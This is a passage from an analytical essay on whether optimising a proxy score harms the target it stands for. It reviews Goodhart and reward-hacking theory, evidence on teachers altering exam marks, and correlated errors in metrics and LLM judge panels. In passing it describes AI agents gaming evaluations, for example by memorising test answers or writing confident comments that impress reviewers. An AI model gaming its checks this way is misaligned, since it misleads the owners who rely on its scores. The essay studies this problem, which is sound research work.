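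Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state that maximises the target, at least one hidden feature is above its floor. Maximising the score pushes all the hidden features to their floors, so under Minimal Balance it cannot also maximise the target. Neth calls the resulting gap ideal proxy loss:

ℓ₁ = (best feasible target) − (target at the score's maximum).

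This is the shortfall. Minimal Balance holds for both starts in the table, and the shortfall is 2.4 in both.

Actual Balance requires more. Some hidden feature must be above its floor at the start, and the start must be better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor. Optimisation will take the feature to its floor, so it must leave the target below its starting value. Neth calls this second gap actual proxy loss:

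ℓ₂ = (target at the start) − (target at the score's maximum).

If the starting state would have persisted without optimisation, ℓ₂ is harm. In the example, the best state with y at zero has a target of 4.25. Actual Balance fails for the start at (2, 2), which has a target of 4, and holds for the start at (2, 3), which has a target of 5. For any start with x at 2, Actual Balance holds exactly when y begins above 2.25. It therefore depends on the hidden starting state, so someone who has only the scores cannot check it.

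Actual Balance also comes close to assuming the first theorem's conclusion. The theorem proves that the hidden feature will reach its floor, but the condition already includes the claim that this is worse than the start. Neth defends that claim as plausible, arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is often some reason for the way things are. One of Neth's examples is a university department whose papers currently have some significance. If the department maximises its publication count until the papers have none, no number of extra papers will make up for the loss.

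That is a sensible presumption about an institution that people have looked after for years. It is less sensible for a coding project whose code was already a mess before the agent started, because there was little maintainability to lose. Deciding which case a given project resembles requires evidence about that project.

### Early gains and late losses

Both balance conditions concern the end state, and Neth stresses that the results hold only in the long run. Stopping early can make a large difference. In the project that began at (2, 3), if the optimiser gives up y only when a higher score requires it, the target stays above its starting value until the score passes about 4.19. The whole net loss of 0.75 occurs in the last 0.06 points. An optimiser without that restriction could have given up y at the start.

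Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a theorem with the opposite conclusion. It shows that, under three assumptions, every rise in the score also raises the target close enough to the start. The first is that the score covers the most sensitive attributes, meaning those that raise the target most per unit of cost. The second is that the target is concave and the cost convex, so returns do not increase. The third is that the optimiser never lowers a hidden attribute without using the freed resources to raise the score.

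Both results can apply to the same project. Suppose it begins at (2, 4), which uses the whole budget of 20. A small increase in x there reduces y by only a quarter as much, so optimisation begins with a gain, as the local theorem guarantees. By (4, 2), a small increase in x reduces y by four times as much. The target starts at 6, peaks at 6.64, returns to 6 at (4, 2) and ends at 4.25. As Neth objects, using the local theorem to rule out harm requires knowing the sensitivities, including those of attributes nobody measures.

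### The reverse Goodhart problem

An online essay, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, separates two claims that people often run together. The first is that maximising a proxy raises the target less than maximising the target itself would, which is close to a tautology. The second is that hard optimisation of the proxy eventually makes the target fall, which need not be true. For any target v that suffers in this way under a score s, the essay constructs a mirror image,

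v′ = 2s − v,

which gains whatever v loses relative to the score. In Neth's example v′ is x − y. Between (2, 3) and (4.25, 0) the score rises by 2.25, v falls by 0.75 and v′ rises by 5.25. The essay concludes that anyone who expects harm must know something special about the target and the proxy.

Several commenters regarded the construction as a cheat because the mirror target contains the score, so the two are bound to rise together. In one commenter's example, GDP is the proxy and human flourishing is the target, so the mirror target is "twice GDP minus human flourishing". People choose GDP because it has correlated with flourishing in familiar conditions, which gives no reason to expect the link to hold far outside them. On this view, the target should drift back to its average once optimisation leaves those conditions. This is a reasonable default, but a return to the average is a loss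 only if the target started above it, so whether harm occurred still depends on the starting point.

Requiring every feature to be good partly answers the commenters' complaint. It rules out x − y, which treats beauty as bad, but not x² + y, a target based on another comment in the same discussion. That target increases with both features, and it rises from 7 to about 18 as the project moves from (2, 3) to (4.25, 0). The two-start example is a stronger objection for the purpose of identifying harm, because it produces both signs with one target that everybody agrees on.

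### Starting on the frontier

*Constructing Goodhart*, another online essay, explains why we might expect losses in practice. It uses the old story in which managers judged a Soviet nail factory by the number of nails it made, so the factory made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If the factory had started with a random mould, a smaller mould would have been as likely to improve the nails as to spoil them. But real organisations do not start at random. Everyone agrees to changes that improve one performance indicator and harm none, so those changes have already been made. The factory is then at a Pareto optimum, where nobody can improve one indicator without making another worse.

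From such a point, raising the number of nails must damage something else. The essay overstates this in concluding that all the other objectives will suffer. Pareto optimality guarantees only that at least one will, and smaller nails might be stronger. The essay also says that the guaranteed loss on one objective need not be a net loss. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism could benefit from a push for quantity, at least for a while. Similarly, the project that began at (2, 4) is on the frontier, so y falls as soon as x rises, but the target stays above its starting value until x passes 4.

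If we knew that a project began on the frontier, we could learn a lot from its scores. In Neth's example, a starting score of 2 would then imply that y began at 4, and complete optimisation would imply a harm of exactly 1.75. But this inference requires us to know the frontier's shape and to assume that the project started on it. The argument for that assumption is weakest for hidden features. When people can improve an indicator they watch without sacrificing anything else, they do so. Nobody watches maintainability in the coding project, so opportunities to improve it in this way may go unnoticed for years.

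The frontier can also move. One commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* allows that trying to maximise the proxy might produce a new method that yields far more of the target than the old one. Suppose such a method raised the limit in Neth's example from 20 to 80. Neglecting y completely would then lead to about (6.3, 0), which is better than the starting point on the frontier, (2, 4).

### Scores that are safe to raise

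Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for scores that can never rise while the target falls. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank any two policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. An observer who knew that a score was unhackable with respect to the target and saw it rise could therefore rule out harm.

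Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because swapping the kitchen for one of the other rooms leaves the owner no worse off. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. Suppose this second score rises from 0 to 1. The owner gains a clean room if the robot had been doing nothing, but loses one if it had been cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Hackability means that a harmful change is possible, but we cannot infer from it which change took place.

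Unhackability also depends on the target's weights. If the kitchen is worth 1.5 instead of 1, the same two-room score becomes hackable, because the robot can raise it by switching from the kitchen to the attic, which now leaves the owner 0.5 worse off.

The central theorem of Skalse and colleagues shows that safe scores are rare. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, roughly one in which the probability of every action can vary a little in any direction. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Some small change in policy will raise one reward function's sum and lower the other's, unless one sum is constant or the two always rise and fall together.

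The two-room score is safe when the cleaning robot can only follow fixed routines, but not when it can choose between them at random. If the robot switches from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the attic one day in ten and nothing on the other days, the score rises from 0 to 0.1 while the owner's value falls from 1 to 0.1. Skalse and colleagues show that it does not help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic. For finite sets of policies, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies differ in how often they take some action.

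The theorem includes no starting state or optimiser, and its baseline is whichever policy we pick for the comparison. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that many of the misranked policy pairs are harmless in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle score badly at dishes while solving climate change, but training is very unlikely to take it from solving climate change to washing dishes.

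### A proof of shortfall

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ) with diminishing returns, and each unit of quality in dimension i is worth wᵢ to the owner. The agent behaves as if its effective weight on dimension i were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ when the evaluation rewards that dimension with weight rᵢ, and (1 − λ)wᵢ when the evaluation doesn't cover it. Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

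Their main proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the owner would want, and that the owner's total value is strictly below the best possible. Uncovered dimensions have the lowest effective weights relative to their true ones, so the agent's allocation differs from the ideal allocation, which is the only one that achieves the maximum. The proposition therefore establishes a shortfall from the best feasible outcome. It cannot establish harm, because the model contains no outcome without optimisation to compare against.

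Whether optimisation did harm depends on what the agent would have done without it. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the agent has a budget of 100, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the optimised agent has effective weights of 2 and 0.5, it spends about 94 on the first dimension and 6 on the second, and the owner gets 12.1 out of a possible 14.1. If the agent would otherwise have wasted half its budget and split the rest evenly, the owner would have got 10, so optimisation was a benefit. If it would have split the whole budget evenly, the owner would have got 14.1, so optimisation did harm.

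Wang and Huang also offer a distortion index, which they present as a way to predict before deployment where an agent will spend too much or too little effort. The index Dᵢ is the effective weight divided by the true weight. One of their corollaries assumes that effort is equally productive in every dimension and states that a covered dimension gets more effort than it ideally should whenever Dᵢ is above 1. This is false. Keep the square-root returns, let three dimensions have true weights of 1, and let the effective weights be 1.1, 10 and 0.5. (These follow from λ = 0.5 if the evaluation rewards the first two dimensions with weights 1.2 and 19 and leaves out the third.) With square-root returns, the agent spends effort in proportion to the square of the effective weight:

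| Dimension | Index Dᵢ | Ideal share of budget | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 33.3% | 98.6% |
| 3 (uncovered) | 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.2% |

Dimension 1 has an index above 1 but gets about a thirtieth of its ideal share. All the dimensions draw on one budget, so a very large weight on dimension 2 leaves less effort for the others, and the corollary's proof does not account for this. Let μ be the value to the agent of one more unit of budget, and μ′ the corresponding value under the owner's weights. A dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index Dᵢ exceeds μ/μ′, which is about 5.8 in this example. The main proposition still holds, because uncovered dimensions have the lowest index, so they always fall below that threshold.

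Even a corrected index would not let an observer infer harm from scores alone. Computing it requires the true weights, which Wang and Huang propose to get from experts or user studies, and λ, which they would estimate by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The index would then show how the agent's effort departs from the ideal, but would not compare that effort with what the agent did before.

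A second proposition concerns agents that use many tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and Wang and Huang assume that a fixed fraction of pairs adds a new dimension of quality. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They cite the main proposition to conclude that the distortion grows too, but that proposition does not compare different degrees of coverage. The number of uncovered dimensions also does not show how much each one matters, or whether the extra tools made the work better overall. Wang and Huang come closer to a claim about harm with their conjecture that a more capable agent could leave the owner worse off than a less capable one, by making its work harder to evaluate.

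### Heavy tails

A final group of results concerns selection in the additive model, where the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy. A heavy-tailed discrepancy can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top options, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls "strong Goodhart's law". Whether this amounts to harm again depends on the baseline. In the paper's main example, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy is independent of it and follows a power law. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal rises, then falls sharply, and settles at the value it would have had with no selection. Strict selection therefore gives a lower average goal than moderate selection, but never a lower one than no selection.

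More generally, assuming that discrepancies are independent of the goal is enough to imply that selection does no harm on average. An option with goal g passes a threshold m if its discrepancy is at least m − g. A better option can pass with a smaller discrepancy, so its chance of passing is at least as high as a worse option's. The options that pass therefore have an average goal at least as high as that of all the options, however heavy the tails, provided the averages exist.

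In this model, harm can occur only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs such a case, in which the discrepancy has the heaviest tails for the worst options. Extreme scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. Yet the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so two of the most obvious checks on a measure would not reveal a problem.

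*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* uses "strong" only for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, and classifies the independent heavy-tailed case as weak. In its example of the strong case, the goal averages 1 and cannot go below 0, and large discrepancies are concentrated on options whose goal is close to 0. Strict selection drives the average goal to 0, a harm of 1 compared with choosing at random. The goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, the reverse of what a simple rule about heavy tails would predict, so how the discrepancy depends on the goal matters as much as how heavy its tail is.

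Drawing on these two papers, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a strong Goodhart regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, because the discrepancy can grow along any dimension that the training objective leaves out. They concede that nobody can determine the regime in advance, since the true goal has no mathematical expression and the tail of the discrepancy therefore can't be determined. Their case for a default rests mainly on the discrepancy having a heavier tail than the goal, which is not enough for harm if the two are independent. That case may still justify the limit on optimisation that they recommend, because a fall from the peak is a loss compared with stopping earlier, even if the system remains better than it would have been with no optimisation.

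## Does evidence of gaming show that gaming did harm?

An investigator who cannot observe the target may still detect gaming, for example by finding memorised answers in an agent's program, or wrong answers that somebody rubbed out and corrected on a pupil's test paper. Such evidence is more specific than a theorem about optimisers in general, because it concerns what somebody did. But it is evidence about the score, and harm is a change in the target. School tests show how much a change in the score can differ from a change in the target, because economists have found widespread tampering with marks and then followed pupils for years.

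### How a cutoff exposes altered marks

In the earlier example of a thousand candidate programs, gaming left no trace in the shape of the score distribution. A pass mark can change that, because it gives people a reason to move scores to that mark. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and honest marking would put 100 pupils at each mark from 60 to 65, but the actual results have 50 pupils at each mark from 60 to 64 and 350 at 65. That is 250 too few below the pass mark and 250 too many on it, so markers presumably raised the scores of half the 500 pupils who would have narrowly failed. Economists call this pile-up bunching.

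Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, looked for bunching in scores on New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, with cutoffs at 55 and 65 for different diplomas. For years, teachers marked their own school's exams. The main sample covers 1.63 million exams that about 515,000 New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010.

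Nobody observed the honest distribution, so Dee and colleagues estimated it. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores near the cutoffs, and used the curve to predict how many exams should have been there. If Fₛ is the actual share of exams at score s, F̂ₛ the predicted share, and m the lowest score that markers might lift to the cutoff c, the missing share is

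(F̂ₘ − Fₘ) + … + (F̂₍c−1₎ − F₍c−1₎).

A similar calculation gives the excess at and just above the cutoff, and the estimate is the average of the two. By this method, teachers inflated about 6% of all exams and 44% of those within reach of a cutoff.

The inference assumes that honest marks would run smoothly through the cutoff, which is plausible here. Only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into final scores, so a pupil could hardly aim for exactly 65. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important cutoffs, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores show no spike. It is harder to rule out that teachers were correcting honest mistakes, because the rules required a second marking of maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. But corrections should lower some marks as well as raise others, and in these subjects nearly all the excess scores were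 exactly at the cutoffs.

Later rule changes provided a more direct test. In June 2010, teachers inflated more than 60% of the exams within reach of a cutoff. The state banned the second marking in 2011, and the share inflated at the 65 cutoff fell below 20%. In June 2012, some schools sent their exams to central marking sites. The share was 0.4% for those exams and stayed at about 12% at the other schools.

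Bunching reveals only inflation that stops at a cutoff. If every marker were slightly generous to everyone, scores would rise without a spike, so a smooth distribution is weak evidence of honest marking. Dee and colleagues note that if such generosity existed, their method would measure only the additional manipulation around the cutoff.

Even where the method works, it identifies how many marks teachers altered but not whose, because some pupils with a 65 earned it. The spike also does not show why teachers altered marks. The practice was already common before school accountability systems arrived, which counts against pressure from those systems as the explanation. In a later experiment, schools with bonuses tied to exam results inflated slightly fewer of the exams within reach of the pass mark than control schools did (41% against 44%). Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted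 to spare pupils the consequences of failing.

None of this shows what happened to the pupils afterwards. The 250 pupils in the invented example might have learned less because they passed, or they might have stayed in school when they would otherwise have dropped out. The marks would be the same either way.

### New York: more diplomas, less advanced work

The reforms that confirmed the manipulation also stopped it, which made a comparison possible. Dee and colleagues compared how later outcomes changed after the reforms for two groups of pupils: those who scored in the range where teachers had manipulated scores, and those who scored safely above it. This difference-in-differences design assumes that, without the reforms, the gap between the two groups' outcomes would have stayed the same, apart from differences in trend that the analysis already allows for.

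After the reforms, pupils in the range were 27.2 percentage points less likely to pass at the first attempt and 4.6 points less likely to graduate. If the reforms affected graduation only by changing who passed, dividing 4.6 by 27.2 gives the effect of one altered exam on the chance of graduating, about 17 percentage points. Dee and colleagues report 16.7, with a standard error of 2.1. Inflating a mark therefore clearly helped the pupil who received it to graduate.

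The same alteration made pupils 9.8 points less likely to take the courses required for an advanced diploma. The standard error is 5.1, so a 95% interval runs from a fall of about 20 points to roughly no effect, and the evidence of damage is much weaker than the evidence of benefit. The fall probably occurred because failing made pupils study. Most of those who failed because of the reforms took the exam again, and some did much better. Dee and colleagues estimate that an inflated pass lowered the chance of scoring 75 or more within two years by 14.4 points. That estimate is precise, but it probably overstates the loss of knowledge, because pupils with an inflated pass seldom took the exam again, so few had a second chance to score 75, whatever they had learned.

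Dee and colleagues also estimate what became of the pupils who failed only because the manipulation had stopped:

| What happened to them | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Retook the exam, passed, and graduated with a normal diploma | 50% |
| Would not have graduated even with an inflated mark | 23% |
| Did not graduate, but would have with an inflated mark | 17% |
| Retook the exam, passed, and went on to advanced coursework they would otherwise have skipped | 10% |

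So inflation would have helped the third group, held back the fourth, and made little difference to where the others ended up. On the paper's interpretation, inflation helps less advanced pupils who are close to dropping out and hurts more advanced ones. Thomas Dee told Education Week (2016) that a pupil close to dropping out is "pretty unambiguously better off" over their entire life, while one with a low exam score but a high capacity for later achievement may miss material they needed to relearn. Education Week also reports secondary analyses in which pupils heading for an advanced diploma became less likely to take and pass advanced maths.

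The published results by subgroup don't fit this division neatly. Advanced coursework fell more among pupils with lower earlier test scores, and the gain in graduation was, if anything, larger among those with higher scores. Dee and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell which pupils inflation affects in which way. The data are stronger evidence that both effects exist than they are for any rule predicting which pupils will experience each one.

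### Sweden: longer education

Rebecca Diamond and Petra Persson found bunching at grade cutoffs in Sweden, in *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests* (2016). As Dee and colleagues describe the study, there was no reform to exploit. The comparison group was pupils whose scores lay just outside the range that teachers could manipulate. An inflated score added between half a year and a year of education. The gain was larger for low-skilled pupils, and there was some evidence that they also earned more.

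Using everybody in the range avoids a selection bias. If teachers tend to raise the scores of able pupils who had a bad day, those pupils will do well later anyway, and comparing them with pupils whose scores teachers left alone would exaggerate the benefit of a raised score. The method requires an assumption about how outcomes would have varied with scores if nobody had altered them, because pupils inside and outside the range would have had different scores even without any alteration.

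### Atlanta: lower reading scores

In Atlanta, teachers and administrators changed wrong answers to right ones on the state's 2009 tests, leaving erasures that state investigators counted. In *The Long-Run Effects of Teacher Cheating on Student Outcomes*, a report for the city's schools, Sass, Apperson and Bueno (2015) found 11,553 pupils in classrooms with suspiciously many corrections, and estimated that somebody had probably altered the answers of 7,064 of them.

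To identify these pupils, they used the 2013 tests, taken after the cheating had stopped, as a standard of honest behaviour. They counted a pupil as cheated if the pupil's 2009 paper had more wrong-to-right erasures than 95% of papers in 2013, which in maths meant six or more. Unlike bunching, this method picks out individual pupils, but it would also flag up to one honest paper in twenty. It also misses cheating by teachers who gave out answers before or during the test, because correct answers written the first time leave no erasures.

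Sass and colleagues also considered treating a sharp fall in a pupil's score once the cheating ended as a sign of cheating, but rejected it. Their analysis used the first honest score, from 2010, to control for ability. Suppose two pupils both scored 50 in 2010, one after an 80 in 2009 and the other after a 60. The first pupil's score fell further, which suggests more cheating. But an altered score still partly reflects ability, so the 80 is also a sign of a stronger pupil, who will tend to do better later. When Sass and colleagues tried this measure, larger falls went with higher later scores, as though cheating had helped. An indicator of gaming built from the scores can therefore make a harmful effect look beneficial.

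Apperson, Bueno and Sass (2016), in *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?*, followed pupils who had been in grades 4 to 7 in 2009. The paper doesn't name the district, but its account of the scandal matches the Atlanta report. They compared pupils from the same school and grade, and controlled for ability using scores from an earlier test that had no stakes for schools, leaving out any that looked tampered with. In reading, cheated pupils scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than similar pupils after one year and 0.12 lower after three. Their English scores were 0.05 lower at first and 0.10 lower by the third year. Their maths scores were 0.07 lower in the first year, with no clear effect after that. A gap of 0.07 is about the difference between having a new teacher and having one with five years' experience.

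Losses were larger for pupils with ten or more corrections, which could reflect a dose-response relationship or the fact that these pupils were weaker to begin with. A cheating teacher can only correct wrong answers, so pupils with many corrections had also got many answers wrong, and Apperson and colleagues found that teachers altered more answers for weaker pupils. If the earlier test didn't fully capture how weak these pupils were, some of the estimated harm existed before the cheating. Comparing pupils within the same school and grade roughly halved the first-year estimate in maths, so differences between schools had inflated it. In maths, pupils with ten or more corrections scored between 0.09 and 0.13 standard deviations lower in each of the three years, which could reflect either lasting damage or a lasting difference in ability.

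The evidence on dropping out is much weaker. Cheated pupils in the oldest grades appeared six to seven percentage points more likely to leave high school early, but comparing pupils within schools and grades reduced the estimate to about two points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Why similar tampering had different effects

| | Sign of tampering | Later outcome | Effect of an altered score |
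|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Spike at the pass mark | High school graduation | +16.7 points |
| New York | Spike at the pass mark | Advanced coursework | −9.8 points |
| Sweden | Spikes at grade cutoffs | Length of education | +0.5 to 1 year |
| Atlanta | Corrected answers | Reading after one to three years | −0.08 to −0.12 standard deviations |
| Atlanta | Corrected answers | Maths after one year | −0.07 standard deviations |

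The New York rows all come from the same spike, so nobody could have told whether the effect was positive or negative by studying the spike more closely. The comparison with Atlanta is looser because its pupils were younger, the tests had different uses and the researchers measured different outcomes.

Changing an answer after an exam doesn't change what the pupil knows. It matters because schools act on the result. A pass can open a door, such as a diploma or the next course, and a fail can bring help, such as a retake or a remedial class. Let A be the value to the pupil of the opened door and R the value of the lost help. The harm from turning a fail into a pass is then

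H = R − A.

For a New York pupil about to drop out, A could be large and R small, because the pupil might never have passed even with another year of retakes. For a pupil who would soon have passed anyway, A was close to zero and R could be large. The effect also depended on the subject. An inflated mark in maths made pupils less likely to take advanced maths, while an inflated mark in global history made them more likely to take it, perhaps because they did not have to spend time retaking history.

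In Atlanta, the clearest candidate for R is remedial help. Apperson and colleagues found that pupils whose answers had been altered were slightly less likely to repeat a year and, in the one age group they could check, about five percentage points less likely to enter an early intervention programme. The programme estimate was smaller and not statistically significant when they compared pupils within schools. But pupils whose altered answers took them over the programme's threshold generally lost more ground later in reading and English than other pupils whose answers had been altered, as one would expect if the missing help mattered.

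The most recent evidence separates the two effects within the same school systems. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Los Angeles and Maryland to measure two kinds of leniency in teachers. General leniency is how far a teacher's average grades exceed what pupils' standardised test scores and other characteristics predict. The other kind is how readily the teacher turns a fail into a pass. General leniency needn't produce bunching, so researchers need an outside test to detect it.

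In Los Angeles, having teachers one standard deviation more generous on average lowered the chance of graduating by 0.8 percentage points, and both there and in Maryland it lowered the next year's test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. Using Maryland records, which include earnings, Denning and colleagues estimate that each year of teaching by such a teacher reduces the present value of the pupils' combined lifetime earnings by about $214,000. Leniency at the pass mark raised graduation by between 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points and had little long-run effect. Teachers who are lenient in one way are usually lenient in the other (the correlation in Los Angeles is 0.86), yet the two kinds of leniency have opposite effects on graduation. Generous graders were also somewhat worse at raising test scores, so it is harder to be sure that the grades themselves did the harm.

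### The choice of target

Whether the tampering did harm also depends on what the tests are meant to serve. If the protected target is what pupils know, the Atlanta results point to harm, and the New York results do so less firmly. If the target is graduation, New York's tampering helped on average. Dee and colleagues roughly estimate that it allowed about 1,000 more pupils a year to graduate, or one percentage point of their sample.

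If the target is earnings, whether the gaming in New York harmed pupils is unknown, because the data end before their careers begin. Several studies that Dee and colleagues cite find that a high school diploma raises earnings, but one found negligible returns among Texas pupils who barely passed their last-chance exam. Graduation is closer to the target than an exam mark, but it is still a proxy for how well a pupil's life goes.

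Linder, Nordin and colleagues (2022), in *Grading Bias and Young Adult Mental Health*, add mental health as a target, which few people would think of when designing a grading system. They followed about 132,000 Swedes who finished upper secondary school between 2001 and 2004, and measured each school's leniency by comparing its grades with results on a national aptitude test that teachers do not mark. For women, an increase in leniency of a quarter of a standard deviation was associated with an 8% lower chance of being diagnosed with a condition such as depression or anxiety in the years after school. They found no such benefit for men.

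If the aim is that pupils who give the same answers get the same result, the altered marks are themselves close to proof of harm. In New York, teachers rescued about 24% of narrowly failing exams at a school near the bottom of the range and 56% at one near the top. They also rescued Black and Hispanic pupils, and pupils with poor behaviour records, less often than others with marks in the same range. We don't need later earnings records to see that this treated like pupils unequally, because the target is a property of the marking itself. The same evidence would not show whether pupils learned less.

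### Who lost the places?

The Swedish benefits may be smaller than they appear, because an inflated grade that gets one pupil into university may keep another out. Linder and colleagues raise this as a fairness problem. Swedish universities rank applicants by school grades or by the aptitude test, so inflation at lenient schools comes at the expense of higher-achieving pupils elsewhere.

Suppose ten pupils with inflated grades take the places of ten others, and a place is worth 5 units to each of the twenty. The winners gain 50 units in total and the losers lose 50. A study that compares the winners with similar pupils whom the inflation did not affect will correctly find a benefit of 5 per winner, although the total benefit is zero. If the comparison group is the displaced pupils, the study will find a difference of 10. If a place were instead worth 8 units to each loser, the inflation would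 cause a net harm of 30. None of these studies adds up the gains and losses of everybody who competed.

How much this objection matters depends on whether the thing gained is scarce. New York did not ration diplomas, so the extra graduates did not take them from anybody. They may still have made a diploma less informative to employers, and Dee and colleagues say that their design can't measure such effects. The objection matters more for university places, which may be limited. Dee and colleagues cite a study of Romania, where cameras in exam rooms reduced both cheating and poor pupils' access to college. If the colleges still filled the same number of places, other applicants got the ones those pupils lost. The objection is therefore strong against any claim that inflation benefited applicants as a whole, but it doesn't weaken the estimated benefit to the recipients or offset the losses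 in Atlanta.

All these estimates also compare altered marks with honest marks on tests that remain in place. Judging whether high-stakes testing as a whole did harm requires a comparison with a world without the stakes. Education Next's *Campbell’s Law, Cheating, and Atlanta’s NAEP Score Gains* points out that Atlanta improved remarkably on low-stakes measures of progress despite the cheating. This improvement does not show what would have happened without the pressure on scores, but it is a reason not to treat the damage to pupils whose marks were altered as the effect of the whole policy. Apperson and colleagues judge that cheating would have to be pervasive for its harm alone to outweigh the benefits of holding schools accountable.

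## Can several metrics, or past data on the target, stand in for measuring it?

The researchers who studied altered exam marks could estimate harm because they had later records of the pupils' graduation, coursework or test results. The owners of the coding project have no such records of maintainability. They could try combining several imperfect metrics of quality and hope that the flaws cancel out. Or they could look for past projects in which somebody measured both the score and the target, and assume that the old relationship still holds.

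### Three measurements of one hidden quantity

Suppose that three metrics of a program all depend on its hidden quality q, and that each has an error of its own:

m₁ = q + e₁,  m₂ = λ₂q + e₂,  m₃ = λ₃q + e₃.

The loading λ₂ is the number of points by which the second metric rises when quality rises by one point. We can measure quality in the units of m₁, which gives the first metric a loading of 1. If the errors are independent of quality and of each other, quality is the only thing that makes any two metrics rise and fall together. The covariance of metrics 1 and 2 is then λ₂ var(q), that of 1 and 3 is λ₃ var(q), and that of 2 and 3 is λ₂λ₃ var(q). The unknown loadings cancel in the one-factor formula:

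cov(1,2) · cov(1,3) / cov(2,3) = var(q).

If the three covariances are 8, 2 and 4, the variance of quality is 8 × 2 / 4 = 4, and the loadings are λ₂ = 2 and λ₃ = 0.5. Two metrics would not be enough, because a single covariance of 8 fits a variance of 4 with a loading of 2 and a variance of 8 with a loading of 1 equally well.

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, apply this reasoning to randomised experiments whose outcome nobody can observe directly, such as a change in prejudice. They show that three metrics with independent errors identify the loadings. The randomised treatment can also identify them, since a treatment that changes the outcome should change each metric in proportion to that metric's loading. Once the loadings are known, an analyst can rescale the metrics, average them and compare the treated group with the control group.

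The method assumes that the treatment has no effect on the measurement errors, which is called an exclusion restriction. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) likewise assumes that the treatment affects the observed data only through the hidden outcome. This assumption is often reasonable for a survey or a medical test. In the coding project, however, the treatment is optimisation of the score, and gaming violates the assumption because it is an effect of optimisation on the measurement errors.

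### Gaming that several metrics share

Suppose all three metrics include the gaming term g from the contaminated-score model and all the loadings are 1, so that each metric is q + g plus its own error. If var(q) is 4, var(g) is 5, and the two are independent, every covariance is 9. The formula then gives 9 × 9 / 9 = 9 for the variance of quality, more than twice the true figure, because the method recovers the variance of whatever the metrics have in common. Data from more projects would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it, and adding a fourth metric with the same gaming term would give the same result.

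The damage depends on which metrics the gaming reaches:

| Metrics that gaming reaches | cov(1,2) | cov(1,3) | cov(2,3) | Reported var(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| All three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Extra metrics therefore protect against gaming that affects only one of them, as long as that gaming is unrelated to quality. For example, memorising test answers may not affect a reviewer's rating of an agent's code. The protection fails if the agent also writes confident comments that impress every reviewer, or if the owners start to reward the average of all the metrics.

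The same problem affects averages, which matter more for harm. If optimisation raises all three metrics by 6 points in a randomised trial, Fu and Green's estimator gives a 6-point improvement in quality, even if gaming caused the whole rise.

Metrics can share errors even when nobody games them. AI developers often use panels of large language models as judges, on the theory that one judge's mistakes will not be another's. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. With n judges and an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

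n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives about 3.5 for their panel. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a still lower figure, between 2.0 and 2.4 effective votes from nine judges.

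Varying the kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different type of automated judge, though it tested only two products of that type. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one way shared errors bias scores. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Training a system on a panel's scores would probably make the problem worse, because exploiting a mistake shared by the whole panel raises the average score much more than exploiting one judge's mistake.

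### Proximal causal inference

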